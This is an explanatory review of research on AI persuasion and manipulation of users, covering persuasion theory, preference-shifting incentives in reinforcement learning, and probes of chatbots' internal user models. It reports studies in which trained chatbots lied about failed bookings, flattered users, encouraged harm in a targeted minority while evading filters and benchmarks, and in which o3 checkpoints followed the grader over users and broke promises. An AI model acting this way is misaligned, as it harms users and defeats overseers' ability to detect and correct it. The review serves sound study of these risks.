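The shop could try asking customers how much they would lose from a bad product. But in the example, A should answer as if she were B, because the recommendations meant for B are worth 0.2 to her and those meant for A are worth nothing. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016) prove a general version of this result in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*. When the receiver has two actions and payoffs are linear, a single signal for everyone works as well for the sender as asking receivers about themselves and tailoring the evidence to their answers. A shop that can only ask therefore still sells 40% of the time. The result can fail when the receiver has more than two actions.

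Inference therefore has an advantage over questions, because a chatbot that can tell from someone's wording and past purchases that she is like A does not need her to answer honestly. A sender may not even need a conversation. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, studies a sender who observes how a population with the same preferences acted in the past, works out which starting beliefs could explain those choices, and picks the signal that does best in the worst case. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), the sender learns over many rounds only from the receiver's actions, even though the receiver also has outside sources that the sender cannot see.

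Such outside knowledge can protect a user. In *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, Guo and Shmaya (2019) describe a shopping platform where a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a customer who buys gains the quality minus 3/4. If he knows nothing else, the platform tells him only whether the quality is above 1/2. Products above 1/2 have an average quality of 3/4, so he buys half the time and gains nothing on average. If he has his own clue about quality, the platform does best to push products of middling quality and let him judge the very good and rather bad ones. A customer with an encouraging clue then keeps some of the gain. But Kolotilin (2011) shows in *Optimal Information Disclosure* that a sender may find a better-informed receiver easier to influence.

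Users can also protect each other by sharing what they are told. In *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024), an advertiser sends separate recommendations to three people with different levels of scepticism. If the product is bad, the most sceptical person receives a negative signal with probability 0.999, and if she makes it public, the other two will ignore any advice to buy. The same would happen in the shop, where the chatbot recommends every good product to B. If he tells A that he got no recommendation, she knows that the product is bad. She would recover a gain of at least 0.2 by checking with him each time.

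### Competing advisers

A single adviser with the wrong aims may be of little use. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, model a user who has to guess a series of yes-or-no facts. She is advised by an AI system that has the answers and whose objective is to get her to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the facts are independent, the adviser's best strategy leaves her with no more correct guesses, on average, than she would make alone. If the facts are related, she may do better, but by no more than 50%. The best case they construct gives an improvement of about 26%.

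This can change completely if a rival adviser wants A not to buy and each adviser can always reveal more than the other has. When A is uncertain but thinks the product is probably bad, she will not buy, so the seller gains by revealing the truth, which is sometimes favourable. The rival likewise gains by revealing it when she is uncertain but thinks the product is probably good. She therefore learns everything and gains 0.3. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) finds more generally that, with two possible states of the world, directly opposed senders always reveal everything unless some sender has no stake in the outcome.

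The example relied on each adviser being able to reveal more regardless of what the other does. According to *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021), Gentzkow and Kamenica showed that competing senders reveal more than colluding ones under this condition. Without it, competition can reduce disclosure, and *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* cites settings in which it does.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply the idea to AI providers. They imagine a doctor using several medical models, each of which favours one drug company's products but otherwise wants the best treatment. If all the relevant companies take part, the biases cancel, so the average of the models' aims is exactly the doctor's. They prove that when some weighted combination of the providers' aims is close to the user's own, competition can serve her about as well as a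 perfectly aligned system would. In one version of the result, she tests all the systems and then uses only the best.

To see how plausible this condition is, they had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, representing the human, and under up to 100 rewordings of it, representing imperfectly aligned systems. The best weighted combination of the rewordings matched the original much better than any single one did. This suggests that combining systems can offset errors that differ between them, but it doesn't help with errors they all share. If every provider earns more when people chat for longer, no average of their aims will match the aims of a user who wants to finish quickly.

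### When the assumptions fail

**The theory assumes that users know how the sender selects the evidence.** The prosecutor's investigation can persuade the judge because the judge knows how accurate it is. Collina and colleagues treat releasing a fixed version of a language model as committing to a rule for conversations. But a company can fix such a rule without users knowing what it is, and a personalised rule is particularly hard to discover because users can learn little about it from other people's experience.

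If users trust the chatbot too much, its influence grows and they can end up worse off than with no advice. Suppose A and B both assume that a recommendation means the product is good. The shop then recommends everything, so A loses 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per product and B loses 3 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.8. If users instead suspect that the chatbot will say anything to make a sale, they ignore it and the shop sells nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no form of communication with a rational receiver can benefit the sender more than the one in their model. They regard systematic harm to receivers as a sign of limited rationality.

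Not knowing which products look better than they are has a similar effect to trusting too much. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that uses AI to identify these products, while the user finds out only slowly. The platform can learn this from the experiences of similar users, according to Brookings' *A model of behavioral manipulation*. Acemoglu and colleagues find that AI helps the user if the misleading appeal fades quickly but harms her if it lasts, and that a larger range of products gives the platform more opportunity to manipulate her.

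**Users update correctly.** People who react too little to evidence are harder to persuade. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, represent them as moving only part of the way from their starting belief to the belief that Bayes' rule gives. If A starts at 0.3 and moves halfway, the evidence has to justify a belief of 0.7 before she reaches 0.5. A chatbot that accounts for this recommends products 0.3/0.7 = 43% of the time, and she gains about 0.17. A chatbot that treats her as updating perfectly aims for 0.5, but she reaches only 0.4 and never buys. In this case a better user model benefits both sides. Pan and colleagues also give an example with three actions in which the user gains more from a sender who misjudges her (0.3) than from one who understands her (0.25). They prove that persuasion never leaves this kind of user worse off than no persuasion.

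That guarantee disappears when people overreact to evidence. If A's belief moves twice as far as it should, the evidence only has to justify a belief of 0.4. The chatbot then recommends 75 of every 100 products, 30 good and 45 bad, and A loses an average of 0.15 per product.

Counting the same evidence more than once is even worse. Suppose three reviews look independent but all report the same test. Every good product passes it, and so do three quarters of bad ones. One pass should raise A's belief from 0.3 to 0.36, but if she treats the reviews as independent, she reaches 0.504 and buys. With this mistake, she buys 82.5% of the time and loses an average of 0.225 per product offered. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) summarises work by Levy and colleagues showing that a sender with enough overlapping signals can lead a receiver who makes this mistake to almost any belief. A chatbot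 could do this by presenting one source in several different wordings, and it would gain from knowing which users fail to notice.

**The standard model assumes that users' preferences stay fixed.** *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (2026) lets information also change how a receiver feels about risk. If the shop's chatbot could persuade B to mind losses as little as A does, it could sell to him 60% of the time instead of 40%. Judged by his new preferences, he would gain 30 − 30 = 0 from every 100 products. Judged by his old ones, he would lose 3 × 30 − 30 = 60. The standard model does not determine which set of preferences should count.

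## Simulations: systems that learn to change the people they serve

A shop can make a sale by changing the customer instead of improving its offer, for example by persuading her to mind losses less. A shopkeeper might do this deliberately, but a system that learns by trial and error can come to do it without anyone planning it. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when a higher reward follows it, and the reward is a number, such as a count of clicks, purchases or thumbs-up ratings. Suppose a film service's system gets a reward whenever a viewer watches a film to the end. It can get more reward by finding films she already likes. If thriller fans finish more of the films they start, it can also get more by showing her thrillers until she becomes a fan. Training reinforces both strategies because both increase the reward.

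### A loop around the user

*AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) breaks the process into four steps: the system tries to influence a person, detects her reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. Like Schrills and Franke, Rosenberg compares this to a thermostat. They pictured the person and the machine working side by side, but in Rosenberg's version the system regulates the person as a thermostat regulates a house, and a paying sponsor may set the target.

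Rosenberg's main example is a man in a coffeehouse who wears glasses that can add realistic figures to what he sees. While he looks away, the system seats an artificial couple at the next table, and they start chatting about their new car. The glasses track his gaze and pupils. When he perks up at a remark about the engine, the couple talk more about performance, and when his attention fades at the sound system, they drop the subject. Rosenberg offers this as a warning about what the technology could do and reports no data. This feedback loop can also be harmless. A good tutor follows the same steps when she explains fractions, sees a wrong answer and tries another explanation, but the pupil shares her goal.

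With chatbots, the loop can run at two speeds. Within a conversation, the model can adapt each reply to the user's reactions to earlier ones. Over weeks or months, a company can collect ratings from many conversations and train the next version of the model on them, which can teach it what works on particular kinds of users.

### Which version of the user counts

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states the problem formally. In the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, a system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the result. The paper adds a variable, θ, for the user's "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges the system's actions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the system's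 actions can change θ. Adding up the reward over several steps therefore requires choosing which θ's reward function to use. It could be the one for the user's state before the first step, after the last step, or at each step.

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural outlook. With his natural outlook, Bob values being left alone at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist he values seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If he starts with his natural outlook and the system acts twice, there are four possible plans:

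| Plan | Scored by Bob's preferences before | Scored by his preferences after | Scored by his preferences at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone twice | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Leave him alone, then show | −90 | 0 | −90 |
| Show, then leave him alone | −90 | −90 | −200 |
| Show twice | −200 | 200 | 0 |

A system that serves Bob's initial preferences leaves him alone. A system that serves his final preferences shows him conspiracy theories twice, because by the end he approves of both showings, including the first, which he strongly disliked at the time. Scoring each step by his preferences at the time also favours leaving him alone, but only because there are just two steps. With a third step, leaving him alone is worth 30 and showing him theories every time is worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The first showing scores 110 less than leaving him alone and each later one scores 90 more, so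 two later showings outweigh the first.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible reward functions and a permanent change from one to the other. A system that scores each step as it happens and plans far enough ahead will change the user if the changed user yields a higher long-run average reward than the system could get without changing her. Making systems short-sighted does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will use it when a more far-sighted one might not.

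Existing training methods resemble some of these scoring rules. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to scoring each step as it happens, since a click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Standard training on human feedback comes closer to using final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them.

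Serving a user's initial preferences also causes problems, though it looks safe. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, it will keep him one and bring him back if he drifts away. The system can even change users for the worse by their own later standards. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. A system that serves this original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then rates each step at −10.

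Another example uses the same numbers as Bob's but a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. Once it has nudged her into exercising, she is glad and wants more nudges. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, yet any rule based only on the rewards and how they change must treat the two cases the same way. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their strictest rule allows a plan only if every version of the user would find it at least as good as doing nothing. For both Bob and Diana, the only plan that meets this standard is doing nothing.

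"Influence" has a broad meaning in this theory. Since θ includes beliefs, a chatbot that correctly tells a woman how long her savings would last influences her reward function, just as it would if it frightened her. Carroll and colleagues also measure influence against what would have happened if the system had done nothing, which is hard to specify for a chatbot that someone consults every day. The theory shows that a system can have an incentive to change people, but someone still has to judge which changes are acceptable.

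### Simulated recommender systems

Researchers studied these incentives in recommender systems before chatbots became common. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by Krueger and colleagues, considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Distributional shift is a change in the data a system receives, for instance because its users have changed. The shift is auto-induced when the system's own behaviour causes it. The recommender can score better by learning to predict its existing users, or by changing its mix of users to include more whose clicks are easy to predict.

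Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist. A change to the learning algorithm or the training routine can reveal it, so good behaviour under one training method is weak evidence of good behaviour under another. They propose managing the incentives directly, which would discourage whole classes of manipulative tactics without anyone having to list each tactic.

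*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, presented a method aimed at measuring and reducing these shifts. The method learns how users' preferences change, estimates before release how a given recommender would change them, and penalises the recommender for moving preferences away from a benchmark of "safe" shifts. In simulation, the penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to the benchmark, and the estimates ranked different recommenders in the correct order.

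The researchers could check that order because they had built the simulated users and knew their true preferences, but nobody has such a record for real people. The method also needs an assumption about how preferences turn into choices, and someone has to decide which shifts count as safe, as in the case of Bob and Diana. These early studies also dealt with systems that select items from a list. A language model can write something new for each person, and a person's reply gives it far more information than a click would.

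### Language models trained on simulated ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a company trains a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta that already had safety training. Another copy of the model played the users and rated the replies, except in one task, where OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings. In each round of training, the researchers collected conversations, picked out those with especially good or bad ratings, and adjusted the model to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. They repeated this with the new model until the ratings stopped improving.

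The study used about 128,000 opening situations in four kinds of task:

- **Therapy talk.** A user describes a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rates the chatbot well if it supports the urge. The trained model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- **Booking.** A user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails. The user cannot see the failure and tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot admits it. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
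- **Advice on an action.** A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumes that a user who goes ahead has a good experience and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- **Political questions.** The user's question reveals an opinion. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

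The original model behaved well except in some of its advice on actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network).

Not all of these tasks show a system changing its user. In the therapy and political tasks, the chatbot replies only once, to a person who already holds the wish or opinion, so it earns its rating by telling her what she wants to hear. This is extreme sycophancy. It could strengthen the wish in a real person, but the simulation is too short to show whether it would. The advice task comes much closer to Bob's case, because the chatbot gains by changing what an undecided person does. But it also depends on the least realistic assumption, that the harmful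 choice reliably leads to a good experience. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic.

They next tested what would happen if only a few users rewarded bad behaviour. In the therapy task, they divided users into a "gameable" group, who approved of harmful encouragement, and a group who preferred sound advice. The descriptions of gameable users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the descriptions of the others implied that they were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It learned this even when gameable users were not described as gullible.

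Such a small group matters because a chatbot that can identify its members can win their approval without losing anyone else's. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users approve only of encouragement and the other 980 approve only of sound advice. A chatbot that has to treat everyone the same gets 980 approvals for sound advice and 20 for encouragement, so the majority protects the minority, much as B's caution protected A in the shop. A chatbot with a user model can give each group what it approves of and get all 1,000 approvals, which removes that protection. The company would only see approval rise from 98% to 100%, and would have little reason to suspect that the chatbot was now telling some people to take drugs.

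Using paid raters offers some protection from this, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it cannot easily tailor them to one rater. When users rate the answers themselves, the model also has what they have said about themselves, which makes tailoring easier.

### Safeguards that moved the problem

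Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data. They also had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before training. They tested several versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles, one with a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

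In the booking task, screening stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of travelling. This is arguably worse, because a traveller without a ticket will eventually find out, whereas one talked out of visiting New York because of the weather may never learn that the booking tool was broken. The screening model often missed this subtler tactic. In the therapy and political tasks, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

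Standard tests were also poor at detecting the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were gameable, the differences in scores disappeared. Adding safety training improved the scores but did not fix the behaviour in the therapy task. Tests that use typical prompts are unlikely to include the cues that trigger the harmful replies.

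The researchers also let one trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes described misleading her for her own benefit. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what actually produces its answer, so the model's behaviour is better evidence than this reasoning, even though the reasoning reads like deliberate manipulation.

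### Learning what the grader rewards

The model in that study was small by current standards. A newer study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what people wanted or what earned reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what people want.

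To separate them, the researchers trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one style of computer code and users who preferred another. For a second copy, they swapped the preferences. If the model follows the grader, each copy will use the style its documents say the grader prefers, even though the users prefer the other. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 followed the grader more when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

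Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then giving it a task it could finish only with that tool. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, a late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, it broke it 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

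These results do not show o3 changing anyone's preferences. Most of the tests involved code, the trend was weaker or mixed on some tests, and the versions tested lacked the safety training that a company would normally add. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It worked well for those trained to please the grader or the leadership, but less well for one trained to please users.

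The study does make one part of the earlier simulations more plausible, because it suggests that large-scale training can make a model more responsive to whoever it believes is scoring it. If the score comes from users' ratings, the model would learn what the grader rewards by learning what each user rewards, so its models of the user and the grader would become the same. Nobody has yet shown this happening in a system of that size. It would benefit users who reward honesty, but it would also increase flattery toward users who reward that.

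### Opinions in groups

People also influence one another, so a chatbot's effect on one person may spread or fade. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as whether parents should be allowed to genetically modify their unborn children. Language models played the people and an AI adviser. Each simulated person rated a statement on a five-point scale and gave a short reason. Over several rounds, they heard from another group member and, in most versions, from the adviser, then rated the statement again. The researchers told the adviser to agree, disagree or stay neutral, and varied what information it had about the person.

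In the simulation's mixed groups, a neutral adviser that knew nothing about the person shifted the average rating by 0.07 points compared with discussions without AI. An adviser that disagreed shifted it by 0.12 points when it knew nothing about her, 0.10 when it had only her latest answer, and 0.21 when it had her profile, which included details such as her religion. The profile also increased the effect of an adviser that agreed, but made no clear difference to a neutral one.

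The neutral adviser had more effect in groups of similar people, where the shift was 0.12. Grisold and Schneider suggest that like-minded people push one another towards extremes and that a neutral adviser pulls them back. But the similar groups had four people and the mixed ones seven, so group size may also explain the difference. All these shifts are small on a five-point scale. The measure also ignores direction and includes chance differences between runs, so even an adviser with no influence would score above zero.

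### What simulated users leave out

Grisold and Schneider ran the group study with three language models. The results were broadly similar across models for which kinds of adviser had the most effect, but much less similar for which statements the simulated people changed their minds about, with correlations of only 0.3 to 0.4. If the choice of model affects whose opinion changes and on what, the simulation can suggest hypotheses about real groups but cannot predict what a particular group will do. The researchers therefore present their results as hypotheses.

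Williams and colleagues gave the simulated users their weaknesses through instructions. The experiment shows that a system can learn through training to find and exploit such a weakness, but it doesn't show how many real users are vulnerable, because the 2% figure is a setting in the simulation. Some real people do reward bad advice. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because it was too flattering, and users have given good ratings to chats that displaced their own judgment. We would need other kinds of evidence to know how common such ratings are and whether a company's training would amplify them.

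The simulated conversations in that study were also short, lasting only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. Carroll and colleagues' theory suggests that longer planning would make some kinds of influence more worthwhile, but this experiment could not test it. Real people may also be harder to change than simulated ones, because they can sleep on a decision, ask a relative or stop using the product. But months of daily contact may make them easier to change, and a two-message simulation cannot capture that effect.

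The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current training methods may reward models for manipulating users, but finds limited systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread or effective in practice. It notes that being wrong has more serious consequences for people outside the laboratory, and that they often hear competing views. The most direct test would be to repeat the training with real users, but in the therapy task that would mean rewarding a chatbot for encouraging some of them to take drugs.

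## Looking inside language models for their picture of the user

The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained encouraged harmful behaviour in gameable users and gave the others sound advice, so its network must have distinguished the two groups. Researchers can look for such distinctions by recording a network's internal activity while it processes a conversation. Programmers could look up what the user model contained in the adaptive programs of the 1990s, but a language model's picture of its user, if it has one, is spread over thousands of unlabelled numbers.

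### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment it has read. A probe uses some of these numbers to predict a property of the user.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents its user's age. She collects 1,000 chats, half with children and half with adults, runs each one through the model, and records the activations at one layer after the last word. To keep the example small, say the layer has only two activations, a and b, though real models have thousands. The probe computes a score, such as 2a − b − 1, and turns it into a probability that the user is a child with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Training adjusts the three numbers in the score (2, −1 and −1) until the probabilities fit the labels on 800 of the chats as well as possible. A chat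 with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 then scores 1.5, which gives an 82% probability that the user is a child. A chat with activations of 0.2 and 1 scores −1.6, which gives 17%. She then tests the probe on the 200 chats she held back. If it classifies 180 of them correctly, its accuracy is 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

This would show that a simple formula can extract information about age from the activations, but not that the model uses that information.

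Steering tests whether the model uses this information. The researcher could add half of the probe's weights, (1, −0.5), to the activations of the second chat. The activations become 1.2 and 0.5, and the probe now gives a 71% probability that the user is a child. This increase follows from the arithmetic whether or not the model uses the information, so she needs to check the model's answers, for example by asking for a film recommendation and seeing whether it now picks one for a child. She should also try random changes of the same size, because almost any disturbance alters some answers.

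Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cue's effect passes through a particular representation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot suggests wearing a dress to a wedding in 70% of replies when the user mentions being a mother, and in 10% when the user mentions being a father. The researcher leaves the word "father" in the text but replaces the activations that represent gender with those from the "mother" version. If the chatbot then suggests a dress 50% of the time, 40 of the 60 percentage points seem to pass through that representation. The other 20 presumably take a different route through the network.

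### Four traits in one chatbot

Much of the research on user models inside chatbots goes back to Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They looked inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, for representations of four user traits: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They could not find enough real conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 chats, each with a specified kind of user, such as a man or an adolescent. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 guess the trait from each chat. Its guesses matched the label in 88% of cases for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it could not reliably judge education. The researchers dropped non-binary users because the generated chats conflated gender identity with sexual orientation.

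The researchers trained two kinds of probe. For the reading probes, they added the start of a chatbot message, "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at the end of those words. For the control probes, they recorded the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the model answers. At the best layer, the reading probes classified 94% to 98% of unseen chats correctly.

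Those figures look impressive, but the words alone may give the trait away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on short sequences of words and letters from the same chats, without using the language model at all. It did about as well as the probes:

| Share of chats classified correctly | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
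| Wording alone | 98% | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| Reading probe | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probe | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |

The programs that wrote the chats had been instructed to make the trait evident, so a probe could succeed even if the network only passed on telltale words. Garg concludes that the accuracy figures neither establish nor rule out a user model. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text. But later layers might also make the same telltale words easier for a probe to use.

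The steering results are better evidence. For each trait, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, steering the model towards opposite values of the trait, and had GPT-4 decide which answer was which. GPT-4 was right in 93% to 100% of cases with the control probes and 80% to 93% with the reading probes, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes that read the trait more accurately were worse at changing the answers, which is a good reason not to treat the reading and steering tests as interchangeable.

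Some changes affected the content of the answers, not just their tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it towards treating the user as someone of low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

The direction for "female" in this experiment might instead represent femininity in general. Such a direction could change advice about hair without being part of the model's picture of the user. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, developed experimental protocols to handle this kind of confounding. It found directions for the same four traits in several open models, and its mediation analysis suggests that these directions help determine the models' answers.

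### Letting users see and change the picture

Chen and colleagues also built the probes into a chat program called TalkTuner. A panel beside the conversation showed the model's current guess for each trait, with a confidence percentage. All four traits began as "unknown". In the full version, users could pin a trait, for instance by setting "male" to 100%. The program then steered the model to match that setting and generated a new answer.

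Nineteen people tried it, most of them students or researchers. They asked for advice on an outfit for a birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chatbot for one task, the panel without controls for another and the full version for a third. After six turns, the panel was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, it was more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%). The study did not collect data on participants' socioeconomic status, so the accuracy of the panel's guess about it is unknown.

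One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the model had classified him as female, which explained the advice. The researchers saw several cases like this, which supports the idea that the probes detect information the chatbot uses in forming its answers.

Seeing the panel both raised and lowered trust. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately it saw them, but nearly half discovered biased answers by changing the settings. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the best settings did not match her profile. Another participant, planning ten days in the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low and got an eight-day itinerary.

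Participants reported a greater sense of control, and valued the buttons most when the model was wrong about them. On average they rated their wish to see the user model at 6.1 out of 7 and their wish to use the controls at 6.0. Five found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy. The study did not measure whether anyone got a better trip or exercise plan. The controls would also work for anyone else with access to them, so a travel company could set the chatbot to treat every customer as rich.

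### Names, jobs and sports

People rarely state their class or ethnicity to a chatbot, but they mention their names and jobs. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, tested whether these hints activate the same representations as an explicit statement. They trained probes for gender, race and class on 2,500 synthetic messages in which users stated these traits explicitly. The messages also mentioned people with different traits, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that the probes would learn to distinguish the user from the other people mentioned. This partly answers the worry that a probe detects the topic instead of the user's traits.

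The researchers then applied these probes to messages containing only a hint, in four open models: Magistral from France, Qwen3 from China, and GPT-OSS and OLMo2 from the United States. In Magistral, the probe separated typically male from typically female first names with a score of 0.989, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. When the hint was a job, the gender that the probes read correlated strongly with the share of women in that occupation in the United States (0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models, where 1 would mean an identical ranking). The class that they read correlated less well with wages, at 0.70 in GPT-OSS but only about 0.4 in Magistral and Qwen3.

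These correlations hold across whole occupations and can be wrong about individuals. Even if nine in ten nurses are women, a model that treats every nurse as a woman is wrong about every male nurse. The associations probably come from the training text. OLMo2's training text is public, and in a sample of it, the share of women among people described as doing a job closely tracked the gender that the model associated with that job.

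Steering changed the models' guesses about the user. When the researchers asked a model whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, moving its activations along the race direction switched its answer.

They also tested career advice by giving GPT-5 a stored "memory" that the user played a certain sport, then making it choose between a stereotypically male job and a stereotypically female one. According to the paper's text, GPT-5 recommended the male job in 83% of cases when the sport was associated with men and 63% when it was associated with women. The paper's chart labels both figures as shares of stereotypical recommendations, which would make the gap much wider. When users asked for the same advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined over 98% of the time and asked for more context, so a test that only mentioned gender openly would have missed the effect.

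It is less clear that gender explains the result, because a model might connect boxing with manual work directly, without first inferring that the user is a man. Mediation analysis could separate these routes in an open model, but outside researchers cannot inspect GPT-5's activations.

Probes trained on explicit statements may also work poorly on ordinary conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on simple tasks with explicit cues about the user added. These probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar examples, where 1 is perfect, but only about 0.4 on a mix of real chats and adversarial prompts. Probes trained on that mix scored about 0.7. The two tests are not fully comparable, because the target in the mixed set was the model's own assessment of the user instead of a planted fact. Still, the result suggests caution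 about Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes, which were tested mostly on single-sentence messages with one strong hint.

### What the model assumes about the user

The research organisation Transluce argues that a probe should match what the model assumes about the user, even if the assumption is wrong, because the assumption shapes the answers. If a chatbot treats a man as a woman, the probe should read "female". *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures "revealed beliefs", the assumptions that show in a model's answers. For example, if someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the chatbot names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan.

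The researchers listed 80 kinds of trait, from gender to how often someone exercises, and generated pairs of a fact about a user and a question whose answer should depend on it. They kept only the pairs for which the model's answer reflected the fact, which left nearly 110,000 examples for the larger of their two models, Llama 3.1 70B. They used these to train a decoder, a second copy of the model that receives the first copy's activations and answers questions about them in plain language, such as what nationality the model has inferred for the user. Unlike an ordinary probe, which handles one trait, the decoder can answer questions about many, including some the researchers had left out of its training.

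The researchers also tested the decoder on real conversations from people who had reported their gender. For the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder identified the person's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when they asked the model directly. To find the model's revealed belief, they had it write an imaginary obituary and encyclopedia entry for the user, and kept only the chats where both gave the same gender. The decoder matched that belief 73% of the time. The 61% on real chats is far below the 94% that Chen and colleagues got on chats written to reveal the answer, though the task and model differ.

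Choi and colleagues also show that how well a decoder reads traits may not indicate how well it can steer the model. A decoder that used a single middle layer read traits about as well as one that used every layer, but it had much less effect on the model's behaviour when used for steering.

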